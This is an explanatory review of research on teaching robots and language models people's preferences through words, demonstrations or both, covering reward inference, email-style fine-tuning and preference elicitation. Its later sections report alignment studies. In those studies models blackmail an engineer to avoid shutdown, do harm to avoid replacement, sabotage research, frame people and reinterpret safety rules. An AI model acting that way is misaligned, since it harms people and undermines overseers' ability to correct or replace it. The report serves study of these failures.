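Even making simple flakes requires some knowledge of which flakes are valuable. At the end of their experiment, Cataldo and colleagues asked the students to pick out their usable flakes. The students chose 542, but only 335 met the researchers' definition, which included a minimum size. Telling the students the minimum size might have prevented many of the 207 mistakes, but it wouldn't have helped them strike better flakes.

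## What do robots and software agents learn about rewards from words, demonstrations or both?

A program can't learn about a reward function from a sentence until someone specifies how the sentence counts as evidence about it. This is less of a problem with demonstrations, because inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards directly from actions. Sumers and colleagues tested how well programs could learn from ordinary messages by building three artificial learners and substituting them for the learner in the words-only version of the object-collecting game.

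### Turning a message into evidence

The first program, the literal learner, splits each message into a tone and a subject. It scores the tone with standard software for judging the mood of social media posts, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from −30 to 30. A classifier then sorts the message into one of the three forms of feedback. The program applies the tone of praise or criticism to the objects the learner has just collected, the tone of a command to everything in the corner it names, and the tone of a description to the kinds of object it mentions.

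The program then assumes that

ζ = f·w + noise

where ζ is the tone, w lists the worth of the nine kinds of object (three colours by three shapes), and f gives each kind's share of the objects the message is about. It starts by expecting each kind to be worth 0, with a standard deviation of 5. After each message, it uses Bayesian linear regression to shift its estimates towards values that would explain the tone. In effect, this is inverse reinforcement learning applied to someone's mood instead of their actions.

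With the researchers' settings, a single message has these effects on a program that has heard nothing else:

| Message | What it is about | New estimates | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, tone +13 | Blue squares | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Praise, tone +17 | Three blue squares and two pink circles | 18.9 and 12.6 | 2.9 and 4.2 |
| Command, tone +17 | Five objects, all of different kinds | 15.5 each | 4.5 each |

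The description makes the learner nearly certain of the value of one kind of object. The praise also raises the estimate for pink circles, even if they are bad and the learner earned the praise despite them. The command raises five estimates equally and leaves each nearly as uncertain as before. Some estimates exceed 10, the highest real value, but this matters little because the learner mainly needs to rank the objects.

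The second program, the pragmatic learner, also accounts for the two habits of teachers described earlier. It takes a message with no clear tone as mildly positive and lowers its estimates for everything the message leaves out. The third is a small neural network that learned to predict values directly from messages and the objects collected. The researchers trained it on 388 rounds from the human games and made further examples by swapping the colours and shapes.

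### Results with live teachers

Sumers and colleagues recruited 148 new teachers and paired each with one of the programs. They also replayed the messages from the earlier human games to each program. Scores are average percentages of the highest possible score over ten rounds.

| Learner | Live teachers | Replayed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| Neural network | 35.0 | 25.3 |
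| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 38.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | – |

The pragmatic program performed nearly as well as the human learners, even though only the humans saw their score after each round. It outperformed the literal program by about 8 points with live and replayed games combined (95% interval from 2.7 to 12.9). Live teaching had no clear advantage overall, but it helped more as the rounds went on, probably because live teachers could respond to the program's mistakes.

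The researchers gave the programs one form of feedback at a time, drawing messages at random from all the teachers, and tested the programs on separate layouts. The pragmatic program scored 58.2 with descriptions, 50.4 with praise and criticism, and 31.7 with commands. With all three mixed, it scored 52.5, so it learned less from an average message than from a description. We would expect the low score for commands from the regression, since the commands in this game named only a corner.

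The neural network improved most when its messages came from many teachers, which suggests that one person's way of writing could mislead it. It also mishandled negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data. We can't infer much from these weaknesses about the larger language models that came later, but they show why a good average score may not be enough for someone who has to teach one particular machine.

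### What a choice of words adds to a choice of flight

People who use an assistant usually want it to do something now, and only incidentally tell it what they like. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied this with a flight-booking game. One player had preferences over eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. The other player, who couldn't see these preferences, had to pick the best of three flights for the first player in each of up to six rounds, with different flights each time.

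Suppose a customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive of the three. A program that considers only the chosen flight will suspect that the customer likes JetBlue, high prices or both. But the customer could have said "the expensive flight", so the wording suggests that the airline matters more. Lin and colleagues combine these two kinds of evidence by assuming that a customer with preferences θ, faced with a set of flights M, produces the utterance u with probability

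P(u | θ, M) = α · P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | θ)

The first term is the probability that the customer would want a particular flight and pick it out in these words. The second is the probability that the customer would use these words to describe their preferences, whatever flights were on offer. A higher α means the customer is thinking more about the present booking, much as a shorter horizon does for the mushroom guide. The researchers set α to 0.5.

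They tested each version on 1,000 new sets of three flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The version that used only the implied choice of flight picked the best one 52.8% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the version that used only the wording and 59.1% for the combination. Adding the wording to the implied choice therefore gained 6.3 points, while adding the implied choice to the wording gained 1.3. Even the combined version scored slightly below the 60.2% that a program would have scored if it knew three of the eight preferences exactly and nothing about the others.

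The test probably favours words. Lin and colleagues used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. The program had to work out the chosen flight from the message, because no customer clicked on one, and it was right only 74% of the time. When the researchers left out the rounds where it was wrong, the combined version's lead over wording alone grew to 6 points after six messages. A real demonstration, such as a click, would remove that source of error.

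What people said helped most in the first rounds, because they mentioned their strongest preferences first. After that they tended to repeat themselves, while each new choice still showed how they traded one feature off against another. This suggests using words to identify which features matter to people and then using choices to estimate how much each one matters.

### Words for the features, demonstrations for the weights

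Several recent robot systems use a language model to identify which features a person's words refer to, and demonstrations to set the value of those features.

In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm learns to hand over a mug of coffee near a laptop, a table and a person. Nineteen numbers describe the scene, including the positions of the gripper and the laptop. With only a few demonstrations, an ordinary learning program can easily base its reward on numbers that have nothing to do with the person's wishes. So the researchers give a language model the person's instruction and ask it which of the 19 numbers matter. For "Stay away from the laptop", it should pick the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

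Deleting the other numbers would be risky, because the language model sometimes rejects one that matters. Hwang and colleagues instead change each rejected number at random during training and penalise the program if its reward changes too:

penalty = Σ (1 − m_j) · |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

Here r is the learned reward for scene s, and m_j is 1 if the language model marks number j as relevant and 0 otherwise. The program learns to ignore the numbers marked 0, but it can still use one if the demonstrations provide strong enough evidence that it matters.

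With this method, the program judged which of two movements a simulated person would prefer up to 15% more accurately than an earlier method, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Both methods received the same sentences, so the program needed fewer demonstrations because it made better use of them. The comparison doesn't measure how many fewer demonstrations the program needs with a sentence than without one.

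Demonstrations can also clarify words. If the person says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one to infer what the person was avoiding. In a test with six simple preferences, it recovered the intended command 76% of the time. Of the numbers it then marked as important, 71% were. That figure was 53% when the model had only the vague command and 79% when the command was clear from the start.

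People also change their minds, or realize they forgot to mention something only after the robot makes a mistake. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system that revises its list of features after each spoken or typed correction. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds distance from the laptop to the list, broadens that feature to cover all electronics, and removes distance from a wooden bowl as irrelevant. It then uses demonstrations to learn how much each remaining feature matters.

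In simple navigation tasks, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. A rival method that could only add features did equally well when the task required only that, but scored 0.59 when the task required widening a feature. In a 12-person study, participants rated FLEX better than both rival methods at understanding what they meant. However, the researchers told participants what to want and showed them the correct path next to the robot's, so mistakes were easier to spot than they would be at home.

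FLEX doesn't use what a sentence says about amounts. From "Stay even further away from the laptop", it extracts only that the laptop matters, which is not new information. It also relies on the language model's common sense to decide how broadly to apply a correction, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for unusual ones. A mushroom guide who says "not that blue one" might object only to that mushroom, but a system like FLEX could mistake the instruction for a general rule, as a novice might.

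The methods compared with FLEX all used language too. *QuickLAP* (2025) looks more closely at what physical teaching adds, combining spoken remarks with physical corrections in simulated driving. Pushing the car away from a traffic cone also pushes it out of its lane, so the correction alone doesn't show which of the two the person cares about. Language alone taught the preferences about as accurately as the combination did, but the combination was more consistent across environments.

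### A robot that explains what it is unsure about

People don't always demonstrate everything they care about. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug upright and pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the distance or just wasn't paying attention to it.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* puts this problem into an equation. The probability that a person demonstrates a path τ is

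P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ β_i · θ_i · φ_i(τ))

where φ_i measures feature i along the path, θ_i is what the feature is worth, and β_i is how much attention the person paid to it. If β_i is close to 0, the path is equally likely whatever θ_i is, so the demonstration carries no information about that feature.

To find neglected features, the robot first uses a language model to remove features that most people wouldn't care about, because those vary a lot between demonstrations, just as neglected features do. It then measures how much each remaining feature varies, compares this with the variation expected from simulated people who either attended to the feature or ignored it, and picks the most probable set of neglected features. The robot says something like "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" and requests new demonstrations. It gives more weight to what these show about the named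 feature and relies on the original demonstrations for the rest. In simulation, this taught the robot more than asking about features at random.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first performed the task as it had learned it so far. In the explanation condition, it named the feature it was unsure about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from people and distance from the laptop.

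| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the quality of the learned behaviour (scale of 0 to 1) | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Average distance kept from people (higher is better) | 0.412 | 0.393 | 0.418 |
| Average distance kept from the laptop | 0.378 | 0.360 | 0.380 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only explanations improved the robot's behaviour. The difference from the other conditions was statistically significant (p < .001) but small, about 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1.

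The demonstrations themselves hardly improved on the feature the robot explained. After an explanation, people kept only slightly further from the laptop than they did without guidance, and they varied more in how they treated it. Some took the robot's remark as a request to show a safe working distance, while others kept as far away as they could. People also became less careful about features the robot hadn't mentioned.

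Most of the benefit came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. Without the special weights, the robot's performance fell slightly in the explanation condition (−0.017), much as it did in the other two. When the researchers applied the same weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But those weights are justified only if the robot has information about what the demonstrator was concentrating on, which it got by asking. The explanation therefore helped, mainly by indicating how to interpret the reply.

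The study is less informative about how well the robot would do on its own. The researchers scripted every explanation to name the right feature, whereas a robot choosing its own explanations might misjudge what it had missed and misdirect people. Participants also heard all four goals of the task before each condition, so the explanations may have had less to add.

Surprisingly, the rollouts failed, even though human teachers usually find out what to correct by watching the learner. People often misidentified the problem after seeing the robot move. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), by contrast, the robot's displays of what it had learned made teaching more efficient, and everyone who saw them got the robot to perform perfectly. Some people who didn't see them never did, even after ten sets of demonstrations. A single rollout before three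 demonstrations may not be enough to diagnose a mistake, whereas people who can watch, teach and watch again have more chances to find it.

### Should a robot assume that people are teaching?

A robot that gives special weight to a demonstration relies on an assumption about the person giving it. Milli and Dragan (2019) asked in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* what happens when that assumption is wrong.

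They give the example of a robot that knows pavement is safe to walk on but has to learn whether grass is allowed. If grass is allowed, someone who is simply walking takes the grass half the time, while someone who wants to teach always takes it. The robot starts undecided and sees a person use the pavement. If it assumes that the person is simply walking, its belief that grass is allowed falls from a half to a third. If it assumes that the person is teaching, its belief falls to zero, which makes it certain and wrong when grass is allowed and the person was simply walking.

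Milli and Dragan proved that a robot does at least as well when it wrongly takes a teacher's behaviour literally as when it wrongly assumes that a person is teaching. This is because a person who teaches a literal robot adapts to it, which can't make its results worse. And a literal robot, by definition, makes the best possible use of behaviour from someone who isn't teaching, so a robot that assumes teaching can't do better with that person.

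But this comparison pairs the robots with different people, so part of the gap may come from one person being a better teacher. The theorem guarantees only that the literal robot has the better worst case, not that it makes fewer mistakes on average. If most people do teach in the expected way, assuming that they do could still be the better choice.

They found a stronger reason for caution in demonstrations from 60 people in Ho and colleagues' experiment with orange, purple and cyan tiles. With simulated teachers, the robot that assumed teaching did better than the literal one. With real people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse, though the difference wasn't significant. This was partly because only 70% of those people fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of someone just doing the task. Simulating this mixture cut the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching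 to 90%, which would still have left it ahead, so real teachers must depart from the model in other ways too.

Milli and Dragan show that a model of people can predict their behaviour more accurately overall and still be worse for inferring rewards, because it may be wrong about the few actions that distinguish one reward from another.

This seems to conflict with the success of the pragmatic program in the object-collecting game, but the reason may be that the program made weaker assumptions. It assumed only that people mention good things and leave out unimportant ones, which its designers based on how teachers wrote. The robot on the grid assumed that the demonstrator had calculated precisely which path would be clearest to a particular learner. Human learners in a later experiment benefited a little from knowing that a demonstrator was trying to communicate, but they may have been better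 than the program at recognising when he was.

Whether people teach may also depend on how responsive the robot seems. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and movements made it seem responsive, and people exaggerated their demonstrations to help it. Designers therefore can't assume that people will behave the same way towards a different robot.

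### Choosing between a sentence and a demonstration

A sensible system would ask for the kind of lesson it expects to learn the most from, relative to the effort. Larian and colleagues have compared how much information demonstrations and other wordless feedback provide, but including language in the comparison requires estimating how long a sentence takes and how often the system will misunderstand it.

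Suppose a robot carries a mug past a laptop, a phone, a bowl and a person. Its user cares about only one of the four and wants the mug to stay at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 centimetres from it. There are 16 equally likely possibilities, or 4 bits to learn. The user demonstrates the shortest acceptable path, which keeps exactly the required distance from the thing that matters and passes the others at random distances. This leaves four possibilities, one distance for each thing, for example 30 centimetres if the laptop matters or 40 if the person does. The demonstration has therefore conveyed 2 bits.

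The robot could now ask for a second demonstration with the objects rearranged. Each of the three wrong possibilities has a one in four chance of also fitting the new path, so on average the robot would gain 1.32 bits and 0.68 bits of uncertainty would remain. If it instead asked "Which one should I keep away from?", the answer "the laptop" would convey 2 bits and leave no uncertainty.

| Request after the first demonstration | Bits gained | Time | Bits per second |
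|---|---|---|---|
| Second demonstration | 1.32 | 16 seconds | 0.08 |
| Sentence, always understood | 2.00 | 5 seconds | 0.40 |
| Sentence, understood 76% of the time | 0.84 | 5 seconds | 0.17 |

Demonstrations in *Robots That Know What to Ask* took about 16 seconds on average, but the five seconds for a short answer is an assumption. The 76% is how often the language model recovered the meaning of a vague command in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues. The calculation also assumes that a misunderstanding is equally likely to point to any of the other three things. The sentence is the better choice as long as the robot understands at least about 61% of answers. If the user needed 15 seconds to compose an answer, that threshold would rise to about 87%.

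The sentence conveys more here because the speaker and the robot both have a word for "laptop". If the robot already knew that the laptop was what mattered and only had to learn the distance, one demonstration would probably teach it more than "not too close". A sentence about something the robot has no sensor for would not help it.

The number of situations the robot will face also matters, as it did for the mushroom guide. If the robot only has to carry one mug past the same objects, it can copy the demonstrated path without asking questions. If it will work in many different rooms, it would pick the wrong object three times out of four by guessing after one demonstration. It could stay away from all four objects, but on a crowded table that might leave no clear path. The more often that would happen, the more worthwhile it is to ask.

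The system also has to account for how much its conclusions depend on its theory of the user. In the example, it assumes that the user takes the shortest acceptable path. If the user exaggerated the detour to make a point, the system would infer the wrong distance, and if the user was careless, it could rule out the true one. Given Milli and Dragan's results, the safer default is for the robot to learn cautiously from a demonstration it didn't ask for, and to infer more from one that answers a specific question.

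Some mistakes are more serious than others, but counting bits treats them all the same. A robot that confuses the bowl with the person may spill hot coffee on someone. It would be reasonable for such a robot to spend 20 seconds getting both an answer and another demonstration before it goes near people, even if the second lesson added very little information.

### Before, during or after the demonstration

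None of these studies compared different orders of words and demonstrations on the same task, but the person has to do different things in each order.

In the first arrangement, the robot learns from demonstrations, acts, and then receives a verbal correction, as in FLEX. The person speaks only when something has gone wrong, so they don't have to anticipate problems. But the robot has to make the mistake first, which is acceptable in a simulation but much less so when it is carrying a full mug over a laptop. The person also has to identify the mistake. FLEX's users could see the correct path, whereas people in the 2026 explanation study who saw only the robot's attempt often corrected the wrong thing.

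Talking while demonstrating can prevent the mistake. Hwang and colleagues' method comes closest to this, because it pairs each demonstration with a sentence, and each can clarify what is vague in the other. But the demonstrator has to do two things at once. Earlier work on narration mostly concerned which steps to take and in what order. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) cites one project in which demonstrators had to use a fixed vocabulary to point out relevant places and actions, and another in which spoken comments helped a robot learn to set a table. Neither project shows how much narration helps a robot learn what things are worth.

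Third, the robot can ask a question after seeing some demonstrations. The robot then has to find the gap itself, which requires several demonstrations to measure what varies and a list of features that includes the one it has missed. In the explanation study, the robot asked in words but the person answered with three more demonstrations, which took about 50 seconds. *Robots That Know What to Ask* suggests first asking whether the uncertain feature matters. A "no" would make all three demonstrations unnecessary, and a "yes, stay as far away as you can" would have told the robot which of the two readings of its question the person had in mind.

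## Do language models learn what people want better from stated rules or from examples?

The robots and game-playing programs needed an equation to turn each sentence into evidence about rewards. A large language model, which learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, doesn't need one. It can follow a request such as "keep it short and don't flatter him" and can also pick up a pattern from a few finished emails. So a person who wants emails in her own voice, or a company that wants its chatbot to behave well, can state rules, supply examples or do both.

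### In the prompt or in the training

A user can put a lesson in the *prompt*, the text that the model reads before it answers. This doesn't change the model, so the user has to include the lesson again next time. A developer can instead *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on text so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text.

| | In the prompt | In training |
|---|---|---|
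| Rules and reasons | A paragraph about how the user likes her emails | Thousands of documents about the rules and the reasons for them |
| Examples | Four emails that she wrote | The same four emails, or thousands of conversations in which the model behaves well |

Teaching by telling and teaching by showing both work somewhat differently for language models than for people. A user who gives a model an example email shows it the finished product but not how she wrote it, much as some of the knapping pupils saw only their tutor's flakes. Fine-tuning on examples makes those texts more probable, but it includes no step for inferring why the teacher chose them over others. A novice who hears that blue mushrooms are bad knows that she should avoid them, but a model trained on documents about a rule learns to predict such documents and may or may not follow the rule.

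Stated rules and examples can both be misunderstood. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, give the example of a user who says he enjoys articles about tennis. He may follow the professional circuit or want to improve his own serve. A few sample articles might not show whether he would also like tennis-themed satire.

### Four emails or a written instruction

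Writing style seems a good case for showing, since people can often recognise their own style without being able to describe it. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people to think of four emails they might need to write, such as one asking an advisor for feedback. For two of the four, each person produced two finished emails, editing a draft by the language model GPT-4 if they wished. They also wrote and revised instructions to GPT-4. They then compared pairs of emails for the other two tasks, without knowing which method had produced each email.

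Each method took part in 128 comparisons:

| What the model received | Model | Wins out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task | GPT-4 | 35 |
| The user's written instructions | GPT-4 | 60 |
| The user's four emails, in the prompt | GPT-4 | 66 |
| The four emails, by ordinary fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | 71 |
| The four emails, by a new method called DITTO | Mistral 7B | 88 |

Shaikh and colleagues conclude that users struggle to put their preferences into words. Their study is good evidence that giving a model either instructions or examples works much better than giving it neither, but weak evidence that examples convey style better than words do. Only the second and third rows compare words with examples on the same model, and they differ by six wins. Many participants were PhD students with practice in writing prompts, so other people's instructions might have done worse.

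How the model learned from the examples made a bigger difference. DITTO used the same four emails as ordinary fine-tuning and won 17 more comparisons. After a short round of fine-tuning, it has the model write its own versions of the user's emails. It treats the user's version as better than anything the model wrote, and the model's later attempts as better than its earlier ones. For each pair, training then reduces

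loss = −ln σ(α · [ln(π(b)/π₀(b)) − ln(π(w)/π₀(w))])

where b is the better text and w the worse one, π is the probability that the model now gives a text, π₀ is the probability that a fixed earlier version gave it, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The number α controls how strongly the comparison counts. With α = 1, the loss starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the user's email and halves that of the model's draft, the loss falls to 0.22.

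Ordinary fine-tuning only trains a model to write some things more often, while DITTO also trains it to write other things less often. This matters because the model starts with strong habits. Emails from GPT-4 were more likely to contain stock phrases like "hope this message finds you well". In a separate test on published writing, GPT-4 still sounded like itself after reading seven pieces by the author it was supposed to imitate, and asking a model not to sound like a language model had limited success.

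One of the researchers also marked which email they preferred in each of 500 pairs written by the model, but these labels taught the model less than four finished emails did. This result comes from one person, but it resembles the finding in *LILO* that one message can be worth many comparisons. Comparing two bad emails gives the model little information about what a good one would look like.

### Letting the model ask

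The email writers had to decide for themselves what to tell the model. Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested whether people convey their preferences better when the model asks them questions. They gave 388 people five minutes each to tell GPT-4 their preferences on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a piece of software should accept. Some wrote a short paragraph. Others answered GPT-4's questions, which were open-ended, yes-or-no, or about an invented case ("Should the following be accepted?"). For articles only, two more groups instead labelled real news items, chosen either at random or by a program for variety.

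GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. The score was the probability it gave to the answer the person chose, so a prediction of 80% for "yes" scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no.

Questions beat the written paragraph in 6 of 10 comparisons, or in 7 of 10 when the researchers also counted how quickly the model learned. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph on every subject, though the study was too small to confirm the difference on the ethics of stealing bread. For articles, questions also taught the model significantly more than labelled news items did, and open-ended questions did especially well. People generally found answering questions no harder than writing the paragraph, and often easier.

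When a language model generates a question such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?", the question already specifies the feature, and the person only has to say how much they value it. In the object-collecting game, the teacher had to specify both the feature and its value.

For email addresses, GPT-4 predicted slightly worse after reading people's rules than after reading nothing. This was the most surprising result, because we would most expect a written rule to work when it has several parts and people have words for all of them. The drop may be noise, but some people also wrote rules that they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted "user@domain.edu". Of the three kinds of question, only the invented cases significantly improved predictions about email addresses compared with no lesson.

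The chat teachers in the object-collecting game could read the values off the screen, but this user had to discover his own rule, and he discovered part of it by looking at an address he hadn't thought of. Teachers can state a rule only as well as they know it, and people seem to know their own preferences less completely than they think.

Both studies used models from 2023. A current model might infer more from a vague paragraph or imitate four emails more closely, so the differences would probably not be the same size today. But the user who forgot about ".edu" would have the same problem with any model.

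### Good conduct, with and without the reasons

Developers face a related problem, because they can't train a model on every situation it will meet. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to correct this.

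Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples from about 10,000 invented scenarios much like the test. Each scenario offered the model an unethical way to reach its goal, and in every training response the model declined. For a second set, they generated the responses with extra instructions, such as telling the model to weigh its role carefully and work openly within the rules, then deleted these instructions before training. The model behaved well in both sets of responses, but in the second it more often explained the ethics of what it was doing.

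The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes. A token is a word or part of one.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
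| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they cut the sets to 8,000 conversations each, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference between 15% and 3%. But the extra instructions may have improved the responses in other ways besides adding reasons.

In responses without reasoning, the model often ignored the chance to misbehave, like a demonstrator who never goes near a bad object. Responses that describe the chance and give reasons for turning it down are much clearer evidence of what the model values.

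The advice data is more impressive because it is less like the test. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, whereas in the test the model has to act. Almost all of the improvement came from the final rewrite, in which Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of the *constitution*, Anthropic's document about the character it wants Claude to have. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. Training on scenarios like the test could bring the test score close to zero and still leave misconduct in situations less like the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

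This favours examples with reasons over examples without them. It doesn't compare rules with examples, because the reasons were inside the examples.

### Stating the rules before giving the examples

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. None was a sample conversation for the model to copy, and most of the stories were unrelated to blackmail. Training on a large set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When the researchers turned the same documents into questions and answers, the model learned the constitution's contents less well. They suspect that models learn facts mainly from documents and learn how to use those facts from conversations.

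A model can know what the constitution contains without adopting it. After this training, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" A human apprentice could make the same distinction, but she would rarely be confused about which view she was supposed to act on.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested documents and examples separately and together. Their method trains a model first on documents that discuss a *model spec* (a developer's description of how its models should behave), then on examples of the behaviour.

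A small experiment with cheese shows why the documents help. The examples expressed preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, that could come from liking affordable things, liking American things, or just a taste in cheese. One model first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American culture. Both then trained on the same cheese examples. Afterward, the first model preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

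The cheese examples were as ambiguous as the pink circle in the object-collecting game, and the documents settled which feature mattered.

The same method worked on a more serious problem. Li, Wichers and colleagues tested two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, in the role of a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. The training examples were short conversations, quite unlike this scenario.

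| Share of harmful choices | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Examples that include reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

These models did far better with the documents and examples together than with either alone. People in the object-collecting game, by contrast, could usually act on a description without seeing anyone else do so. This may be because people already know how to apply a statement like "blue ones are bad", whereas a model needs examples to connect what it has read to its own behaviour.

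On Qwen3-32B, however, the documents mattered less as the number of examples grew. Li, Wichers and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000, and with enough examples that included reasoning, misconduct approached zero with or without the documents. Misconduct could hardly fall further, so we can't tell from this test whether the documents would still have helped in harder situations. In the paper, models needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples with the documents, but this comparison doesn't count the documents' 41 million tokens.

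### Bare rules, longer rules and reasons

A developer can make written rules more useful by explaining them or by adding detail. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared the two approaches using three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for each, and one added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with reasons. They trained a model on each spec along with examples, using the same amount of training text for all three.

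Reasons and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with bare rules. Reasons did more to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety rules to justify doing harm, which is easier when a model knows only a rule's wording. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

OpenAI makes a similar argument for its revised Model Spec of October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand human intentions and values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach these values, and the company concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Its argument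 is a reason to expect explanations to help, but for now the evidence has to come from elsewhere.

The Spec also warns against inferring too much. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on the risks of both extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody foresaw, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. If a user asks for an angry email that he may regret, the model can raise the point, but it shouldn't act as if he had already changed his mind. The literal and pragmatic learners in the mushroom experiments faced the same choice, and they too could do worse by assuming too much about what the guide meant.

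### Good conduct that spread without documents

OpenAI's research gives some reason to doubt that a model has to read about principles first. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded a model for good answers in realistic conversations about health, law, engineering and other fields. A good answer might admit that a medical study can't be verified, or refuse to rush a risky software update for a VIP visit. These conversations made up 5% of the training, and a comparison model received standard training in their place.

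The model improved by an average of 9.1 percentage points across 53 tests that were unlike the training conversations. It improved on 44 of them, 30 by a statistically significant amount, and got significantly worse on three. In another version, all the rewarded conversations were about health, and the model still cheated less in programming tasks and was less deceptive.

The study had no group that trained on principles, so we can't tell whether principles would have worked better. But it does show that training on conduct can generalise a long way, so the disappointing fall from 22% to 15% at Anthropic looks less like a general limit on examples. Several differences could explain the gap. The Anthropic scenarios all resembled one another, while Jagadeesh and colleagues covered twelve fields and fifteen traits. They also rewarded their model for its own answers instead of having it copy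 someone else's, which is closer to the praise and criticism in the object-collecting game than to a demonstration. Words still played a part, because the rewards were based on written criteria for a good answer in each conversation.

### How far the human pattern carries over

In the human experiments, language had its biggest advantage when the rule was complicated and both teacher and learner had words for its features. None of these studies of language models varied how complicated the rule was, so they can't directly test whether language helps more with complicated rules. The cheese experiment supports the importance of having words for the features, since naming the right feature changed what the model learned from identical examples. The email address results count against the overall pattern, although this seems to be because people didn't know their own rules.

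The six extra wins in the email study give only modest support to the idea that examples are best for teaching style. OpenAI has dropped most of its written guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), but its reason is that style should adapt to what each person prefers, so the change doesn't show that style is hard to put into rules.

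The amount of teaching also differs. The human demonstrators had only ten short turns, whereas a developer can have a language model write 80,000 examples. If the examples are varied enough, most wrong rules will conflict with at least one of them, which may be why examples with reasoning caught up on Qwen3-32B. Words should therefore have a smaller advantage for a developer with a large budget than for a user with five minutes.

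More examples don't help if they all leave the same question open. A million cheese preferences that fit both affordability and patriotism wouldn't show which of the two the teacher had in mind. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about the new examples in OpenAI's Spec. He argues that in many of them, several considerations support the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do when they conflict.
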